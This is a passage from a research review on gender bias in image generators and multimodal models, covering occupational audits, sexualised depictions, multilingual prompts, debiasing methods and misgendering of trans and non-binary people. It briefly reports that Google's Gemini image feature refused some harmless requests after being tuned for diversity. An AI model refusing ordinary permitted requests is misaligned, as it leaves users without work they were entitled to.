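Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures for the most segregated jobs but showed too few women in the mixed ones. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 showed far fewer women than the workforce figures in both kinds of job. These comparisons use percentages that are not exact counts of women, since some of the image clusters behind them also contain many pictures from prompts for non-binary people. But a second method gave the same ranking. When a captioning model used a gendered word to describe a picture, the word referred to a woman in 38% of cases for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2.

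Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular systems that other developers had built from Stable Diffusion. The images varied considerably in diversity from system to system, so later training can change a bias that a model inherits.

### Are newer generators better?

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They generated 100 pictures for each occupation with each model, using five gender-neutral prompts. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from version 3 Medium. The newest model showed more women as teachers and social workers but fewer as pilots. Men made up 98% of its pilots, compared with 80–88% in the earlier models.

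The rise in SDXL is less certain than the overall male majority. Gupta and Brown generated all the pictures at 512 × 512 pixels, but SDXL was designed for 1024 × 1024 and tends to produce poor pictures at the smaller size. They used DeepFace, a program trained mostly on real photographs, to assign the genders, and checked only 50 of its labels by hand.

Vandewiele and colleagues hand-labelled pictures from six open models, SDXL and five of the top-ranked open generators in 2025. All six models showed every nurse as a woman. Surgeons were men in 92–100% of the pictures from five models, but in only 23% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The paper's abstract describes surgeons as predominantly male in all six, which is incorrect for FLUX.1-dev.

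Changing one adjective in the prompt could shift the share of men more than switching models did. The researchers asked for a plain, "neutral", "corporate", "aesthetic" or "beautiful" portrait of each person. In FLUX.1-dev, men's share of surgeons ranged from 5% in "beautiful" portraits to 67% in "corporate" ones. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, men's share of paramedics ranged from 21% to 94%. Qwen-Image barely responded to the adjectives, and showed every hospital director as a man regardless of which was used. A comparison based on one prompt could therefore rank the models' bias incorrectly.

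### Everyday scenes and unspecified people

Most audits focus on jobs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also covered everyday activities, places and objects. They wrote 3,217 prompts and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families. A VLM classified perceived gender from a cropped image of each person, to limit the influence of the background. The researchers removed pictures with no recognisable man or woman and pictures that showed both, which left about 2.3 million.

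The table gives the average percentage of pictures that showed women, for a selection of topics.

| Topic | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88 |
| Shopping | 83 |
| Laundry | 68 |
| Washing dishes | 66 |
| Teaching | 63 |
| Job interviews | 41 |
| Ordinary work | 34 |
| Making or worrying about money | 24 |
| Computer gaming | 9 |
| Car maintenance | 8 |

Gender imbalance was more extreme for occupations than for everyday scenes. Women made up about 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs and 1% of those in construction jobs, while for objects the most common result was about 40% women. Studies that test only occupations therefore focus on cases where the imbalance is unusually large. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

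Not every commercial generator defaults to men, although Girrbach and colleagues describe men as the general default. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of people with no stated job or setting. Each model produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts, and DeepFace again assigned the genders. The table gives the percentage of women.

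| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "a person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "an individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |

The two systems had opposite defaults, and swapping one apparently neutral word for another reversed the majority in GPT Image. Balestri suggests that the model associates "someone" with women. A hidden step that rewrites prompts before they reach the generator could produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. DeepFace classified more than 96% of the people as white, so Gemini's many women were not racially diverse.

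### Clothing, smiles and sexualised pictures

An image generator could show equal numbers of men and women and still depict them differently. A story about a manager can leave out her expression, pose and clothes, but a portrait of her has to show them.

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, measured expression and pose in 15,300 DALL·E 2 pictures covering 153 occupations. Women smiled and tilted their heads downwards more often than men did, particularly in jobs that employ mostly women. Both differences were larger than in Google Images results for the same jobs. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied clothing by changing "a man" to "a woman" in otherwise identical prompts and counting how often items such as shirts and dresses appeared. This method can show whether a generator dresses men and women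 differently for the same job.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared pictures from neutral, masculine and feminine versions of the same prompt and found that the objects and layout changed as well as the person. Pictures from the neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones. In the commercial systems, Balestri noticed that women often wore visible make-up, while men more often appeared in flatter, cooler light. He based this on looking through the pictures rather than counting. The make-up also affected his skin-tone measurements, because blush made women's skin register as darker. A measured difference in skin tone can therefore reflect how the generator presents women.

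Sexualised depiction is a more serious failure. In a 2023 paper on sexual objectification bias, Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models trained on web data. The models associated emotions less strongly with pictures of partly undressed women than with those of fully clothed women. They also associated professional women with sexual descriptions more than they did professional men. Generators that use CLIP, including Stable Diffusion, produced sexualised pictures of female subjects much more often than of male ones, even when not prompted to.

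These results don't establish that CLIP causes the sexualised output, because the image-generating part of Stable Diffusion learned from similar web pictures. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, describe early audits of such generators, but the training pictures give a more direct clue. *GLEaN* (2026) found sexualised costumes among pictures of nurses in LAION-2B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found that Stable Diffusion sexualised women from some non-Western regions more, so an average over all women would understate the problem for these groups.

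Luccioni and colleagues recount that when OpenAI removed explicit pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, it found that bias increased. If pictures of women are more often explicit than pictures of men, a filter removes proportionally more pictures of women, and the model learns from data with a higher share of men. OpenAI then had to correct for the imbalance its filter introduced.

### How language affects the picture

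Bias in the text encoder, such as a CLIP embedding of "nurse" that leans towards women, affects the picture from the start. Smith and colleagues note that developers often use a pretrained encoder without changing it. Some generators use T5, so associations it learned from text alone can affect who appears in the picture. The image-generating network can then strengthen or weaken these associations.

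The prompt's language also matters. English "doctor" has no grammatical gender, but German has the masculine "Arzt" and the feminine "Ärztin". Speakers often use the masculine form for doctors in general, so the prompt "ein Arzt" might mean a male doctor or any doctor. A picture of a man is a reasonable response if the prompt means a male doctor, but a biased default if it means any doctor.

Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built the MAGBIG benchmark to test image generators with prompts about occupations and personal traits in several languages. The generators they tested had strong gender biases that differed between languages. Describing the job indirectly, to avoid a gendered noun, reduced the bias only somewhat and made the pictures match the prompts less well. The indirect wording removes the grammatical cue but leaves the stereotype about the job, and it gives the model a more complicated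 sentence to process.

*Beyond Content* (2025) separated the effect of grammatical gender from that of stereotype by using nouns for which the two conflict. The French "une sentinelle", for example, is feminine but means a guard, a role people usually associate with men. Grammatical gender changed who appeared in the pictures, so an audit in English can miss a bias that French or German users encounter.

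### Prompts, guidance and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to add words to the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues found that "from diverse cultures" produced a wider range of people for some prompts, including "software developer" and "flight attendant", but not for descriptions with strong racial stereotypes. A company can also add terms such as "female" to some requests automatically. This works without changing the model, but the added words can alter other parts of the picture. Style words such as "corporate" and "beautiful" affected the gender of hospital staff, and adding a gender term could likewise affect the style.

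Such a fix may also work in only one version of a product. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse, and many observers guessed that it added words to prompts. Bianchi and colleagues judged examples from the first page of results and found a range of masculine and feminine features in DALL·E 2's occupation pictures. Luccioni and colleagues measured thousands of pictures made through OpenAI's programming interface and found that DALL·E 2 showed the fewest women of the three systems they studied. Their study is better evidence about the average, but they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

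Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the prompt alone and intervenes while the model makes the picture. At each step, the model predicts which part of the random noise to remove. When a prompt contains an occupation on a list, Fair Diffusion picks a gender at random, with probabilities that the user sets, and adjusts each prediction. In simplified form, the adjustment towards a woman is

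new prediction = ordinary prediction + *w* × (prediction for "female person" − prediction for "male person")

where *w* sets the strength. With probabilities of one half, about half the pictures should show women if the adjustment always works. Because the rest of the prompt still guides the picture, much of the scene can stay the same. The method has to recognise the prompt as one that needs balancing, however, so a list of occupations won't help with "a person doing laundry".

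Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of pictures and use a classifier to estimate the gender of each person. They then assign each picture a target gender, so that the batch has the desired mix with as little change as possible, and train the model towards those targets. The fine-tuned model needs no list of prompts or extra step during use. But the training relies on the classifier's estimates, so any errors in them distort what the model learns.

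Lin and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1-dev, to compare several methods that need no retraining. The table gives the percentage of pictures showing whichever gender was more common for each occupation, averaged over five occupations of each type. A score of 50 is an even split.

| Method | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 98.6 |
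| SFID | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| ForcePrompt | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| FairImagen | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| BioPro | 58.6 | 62.2 |

ForcePrompt reduced the imbalance in male-stereotyped jobs but left no gender variety in female-stereotyped ones. Pushing every picture towards women would produce this pattern, so a remedy has to account for which gender each prompt already favours. BioPro came closest to an even split, and it showed the wrong gender in only 0.2% of pictures when the prompt specified one.

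### Gemini's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. Users had shared its pictures of people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers and women as popes. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

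Most of the dispute concerned race, but gender raises the same difficulty. Neither "a pope" nor "a doctor" contains a gendered word, but popes have historically been men, while a doctor can be of any gender. A system that looks only for words such as "man" and "woman" will treat both prompts as neutral.

### Which mix of people is the right one?

Researchers disagree about what gender balance an image generator should produce when the prompt leaves gender open. Smith and colleagues distinguish equal representation from proportional representation, which matches outside figures such as labour statistics. Women hold about 87% of US nursing jobs, so 100 pictures of nurses should include 50 men under the first target and about 13 under the second. The choice of target can change whether a model appears biased. In the jobs with the fewest women, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was within about one percentage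 point of the workforce figure but more than 40 points from an even split.

Labour statistics suit a user who wants a realistic picture of a workforce, but they vary with the country and the job category. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a figure of 46% women, which combines janitors (about 29%) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Girrbach and colleagues had no comparable statistics for most everyday scenes. Images that match the workforce also reproduce whatever discrimination shaped it.

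Showing women and men in equal shares avoids these problems and may weaken stereotypes, since Guilbeault and colleagues found evidence that searching for pictures of occupations strengthens people's gender associations. But it misrepresents jobs held mostly by one gender, which matters if the picture illustrates a news report about them.

A third option is to follow the user's intent. Lin and colleagues follow explicit prompts and aim for equal shares when prompts are neutral. This seems the most sensible default, provided that "explicit" includes historical and other context as well as gendered words. Developers can set both Fair Diffusion and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning to aim for a mix other than 50:50, so equal shares are not a technical requirement.

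Developers also have to decide what distance from the target is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure this distance without setting a limit. A limit of five percentage points would be too strict for a test with 100 pictures per prompt, because a perfectly balanced generator would often fail by chance.

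## Whose idea of gender do these methods measure?

Anyone who sets a target of 50 men and 50 women assumes that everyone pictured is one or the other, and that an observer can tell which. Tests on text rely on the same assumptions but use different evidence of gender. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes several things that linguists call gender, including the grammatical class of a noun, the meaning of a word such as "father", and the gender a speaker takes someone to have. Any of these can differ from a person's gender identity, their own sense of their gender.

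### What a pronoun records and what a photograph shows

*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviews 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and records what each used as evidence of gender. Of these, 52 used pronouns, 46 used word lists, 35 used matched pairs such as "king" and "queen", and 29 used first names.

A pronoun records how a writer refers to somebody, and people who share a pronoun do not all share a gender. Devinney and colleagues still consider pronouns one of the better options in English. The gender associated with a name depends on the country. "Andrea", for example, is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in German. Word lists can carry assumptions about bodies. One popular list includes "uterus" and "testosterone", and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as an appropriate pair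 for "she" and "he". Both choices overlook transgender people.

The gender label on a photograph usually records how the person looks to an annotator or classifier, but multimodal tests often treat it as the person's own gender. *VisoGender* counts "her" as correct if annotators perceived a woman. If the picture showed a trans man whom the annotators took for a woman, a model would lose a point for choosing "his" and gain one for misgendering him. In their study of image generators, Girrbach and colleagues found that the VLM they used as a classifier matched 228 of 229 *VisoGender* labels. This agreement does not establish that the model or the annotators were right about how the people in the pictures identify.

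COCO's annotators wrote "man" or "woman" after looking at the photograph, so their captions are another judgement of appearance, not independent evidence of gender. A caption from a news site may come from someone who knows the person. If that caption uses "they" and a classifier labels the person female, a study that merges the two records will treat a real difference as noise.

### How each field defines gender

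Devinney and colleagues collected their papers in two rounds, in 2020 and 2021. A paper could fall into several of their categories.

| How the paper treats gender | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Does not clearly define gender | 62 | 24 |
| Includes non-binary people in theory and method | 1 | 4 |
| Includes transgender people in theory and method | 1 | 7 |

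The share of papers limited to two genders fell from 93.6% in the first round to 82% in the second. Part of that drop may reflect how the researchers found the papers, since the first round came mostly from an existing bibliography and the second from a random sample of search results. About half of the papers in each round never clearly defined gender, and about a third of those in the second round noted that gender is not binary but still used a binary method.

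For vision, the closest equivalent is *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018), a study of automatic gender recognition, the task of classifying people's gender from pictures. Keyes examined 58 papers on the task published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. One paper suggested that a picture labelled female showed "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender. Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used gender recognition software to study people's behaviour, mostly on social media. None mentioned transgender people or any limit in the definition of gender built into the software.

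These counts only modestly support Bartl and colleagues' claim that language researchers increasingly draw on social theories that could also help vision research. The share of papers that treat gender as binary is almost the same in Keyes's sample and in Devinney and colleagues' first round. The samples are also not directly comparable, because Keyes studied papers that build or test gender classifiers, while Devinney and colleagues studied papers about bias, whose authors had more reason to think about gender. A fair comparison would need vision papers about bias from the same years.

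The second Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing required every submission to state which harms it addressed and who suffered them. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed these statements. Vision conferences could adopt the same requirement without developing any new technique.

Vision researchers would not have to import the theory, however, because Keyes had already applied it to images. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) also criticised image databases for not engaging critically with their race and gender categories. Both papers appeared in a journal on human-computer interaction, so the gap may have more to do with what vision researchers read than with what has been published. Theory also can't supply evidence that a portrait lacks, such as the person's pronouns.

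### Face classifiers and transgender people

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial products against how people described themselves. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and counted a classification as correct if it matched the hashtag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
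|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The products could answer only "male" or "female", so Scheuerman and colleagues set the products' accuracy on those 1,050 photographs at zero without needing to run a test. One genderqueer person's caption asked people not to use "girl" or "she", but every product classified the person as female.

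These products are old, and people who post under #transman may not look like trans men in general, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss. An audit that uses perceived labels, such as *Gender Shades*, could not have found it, because it would have counted a trans man as a woman if annotators saw him as one. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports that most gender-recognition tools still output "male" or "female", and that existing datasets have only those two categories.

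### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

Text tests can include non-binary people, whose gender is not simply "man" or "woman", by stating their pronouns. The MISGENDERED benchmark does this with sentences such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a missing pronoun. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a recently coined alternative to "he", "she" and "they". Language models from before 2023 filled in the correct pronoun 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. Worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy for neopronouns to between 45% and 65%.

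Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found clear improvement on "they" but inconsistent results on neopronouns. They also added a reverse task, in which the model is given "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. The expected answer is "non-binary", which assumes that a pronoun settles a person's gender, and Devinney and colleagues point out that it doesn't. The test also assumes that "Alex" is a man's name, although many women use it.

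German is a harder test because its articles and nouns carry gender, as well as its pronouns. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) gave seven models sentences about a person, such as a vet, and had them choose among "er" (he), "sie" (she) and the neopronouns "xier" and "en". When no earlier sentence established the pronoun, the models almost always chose correctly for masculine and feminine nouns. For gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose a neopronoun, even though the researchers counted either one as correct. The models could reproduce a neopronoun when an introductory sentence had used it.

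Accuracy fell sharply for every pronoun when Mewes and colleagues added a sentence about another person with different pronouns. Most errors repeated the other person's pronoun, so the models were confusing the two people as well as handling rare words badly. Human annotators made no mistakes on a sample of 600 items. None of the models was newer than 2024, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so current systems may do better.

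These tests also simplify how people use pronouns. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of measuring misgendering, notes that its datasets give each person one set of pronouns, although some people use several.

A model can get every pronoun right and still portray non-binary people badly. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews with people of different genders about ChatGPT's responses to prompts about a non-binary person, a woman, a man and a "person". Non-binary and transgender participants called the non-binary portrayals condescending and stereotypical, and one objected that they reduced the person's identity to "a struggle because of their gender". Some participants liked the neutrality of the "person" responses, while others thought it left non-binary people out.

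### Non-binary people in generated pictures

Girrbach and colleagues looked for non-binary people in pictures generated from neutral prompts. When they added "nonbinary" to their classifier's options, it assigned that label to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about 0.006%. They also checked a sample of the pictures in which the classifier could not recognise anyone's gender. They found no evidence of non-binary people in this sample, which showed infants, non-human creatures, and people who were blurred, distant or partly hidden.

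A low count of people labelled androgynous doesn't show whether the generators rarely produce androgynous people or the classifier rarely uses the label. There is also no correct count to aim for, because non-binary people don't share a look. A generator can depict a non-binary person whom every viewer takes for a man or a woman.

When a prompt asks for a non-binary person, an image generator can show that identity only through appearance, which invites stereotypes. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), Ungless, Ross and Lauscher compared three image generators and found that they depicted people with some transgender and non-binary identities as less human, and in more stereotyped and more sexualised ways. Those generators are now old, and in 2025 Girrbach and colleagues still left prompts that name a gender identity to future research.

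### Region and dress in CLIP

Ideas of what a man or woman looks like also vary by place. For *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) collected pictures of men and women from searches in nine regions, as they did for *Multimodal Bias*. They measured how close CLIP placed the pictures to adjectives such as "heroic" and "caring", to occupations, and to positive and negative words.

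For each region, Mandal and colleagues added up the similarity scores for men's pictures and for women's, and took the absolute difference between the two totals as the gender difference. It tended to be larger where countries did worse on the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index. The correlation was −0.84 for adjectives, −0.78 for occupations and −0.62 for positive and negative words, although with only nine regions the last could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that bias was highest for regions in the Global South.

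Two rows of their results for adjectives suggest a different reading.

| Region | Men, masculine words | Men, feminine words | Women, masculine words | Women, feminine words | Gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| South Asia | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The North American pictures follow the stereotype, with men closer to masculine words and women closer to feminine ones. The South Asian pictures of both men and women are closer to masculine words, by 0.07 each. The gender difference for North America is still zero, because adding the masculine and feminine words together cancels out the stereotype. The study is good evidence that CLIP's treatment of pictures of men and women varies by region, but not that it stereotypes women from the Global South most.

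Its finding about clothing doesn't depend on that formula. CLIP placed "terrorist" closest to pictures of women from South-East Asia and from West Asia and North Africa. When the researchers gave CLIP a picture of two women, one in a headscarf, and asked "Who is the terrorist?", a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer highlighted the woman in the headscarf. This result fits the similarity scores, but it comes from a single picture, and the question presupposes that one of the women is a terrorist. A headscarf can signal both gender and religion, so a gap between men and women from these regions may partly measure bias against Muslims.

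### The case for perceived labels, and the replies

The best argument for measuring perceived gender is that discrimination often depends on perception. An employer who rejects someone because of a photograph is reacting to how that person looks, and an image model may have no other information. Perceived gender is therefore the right variable for testing whether a model treats people who look like women differently, but the results for trans women show that it is not enough for testing whether a product works for all women.

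In the LAION-400M study, Girrbach and colleagues add practical reasons for using only two gender categories. They could not ask the people in some 200 million detected boxes how they identify, and human annotators chose "nonbinary" for under 1% of the people in FACET. They analysed groups rather than individuals. They also concede that their method contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, and that automatic labelling could make current social norms look like objective truth.

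Keyes rejects the idea that misclassifying transgender people is an acceptable error, because the errors fall mainly on one group. The objection is strongest against systems that act on individuals. Some papers propose cameras that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, which could expose a transgender person to harassment or a police call. An audit that publishes only totals doesn't single anyone out in this way, but someone could reuse its labels or classifier in a system that does.

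Limits on release address that risk. Girrbach and colleagues consider sharing their gender labels only on request and rule out using them for surveillance and commercial profiling. Scheuerman and colleagues went further and destroyed their photographs after the analysis, so other researchers can't check the results on the same pictures.

An "unclear" category, such as the one in the LAION-400M labels, means a classifier doesn't have to guess the gender of people who are hidden or blurred. But when a non-binary person's face is visible, the classifier will usually still choose male or female.

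Another option is to drop gender labels. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer companies to use descriptions such as "long hair" or "make-up". This suits a product that only needs to describe a picture, but an auditor checking whether a system treats women worse would still have to decide which people are women.

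Self-identified data answers more of the objections. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes a test-only collection of photographs whose subjects reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age group. It has more than 10,000 pictures of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Nature Asia (2025) reports that FHIBE's makers found it challenging and expensive to produce. It is also far smaller than LAION-400M, and pronouns are only evidence of gender. Still, if annotators recorded the gender they perceived in the same pictures, researchers could count how often a model agrees with the annotators but misgenders the person.
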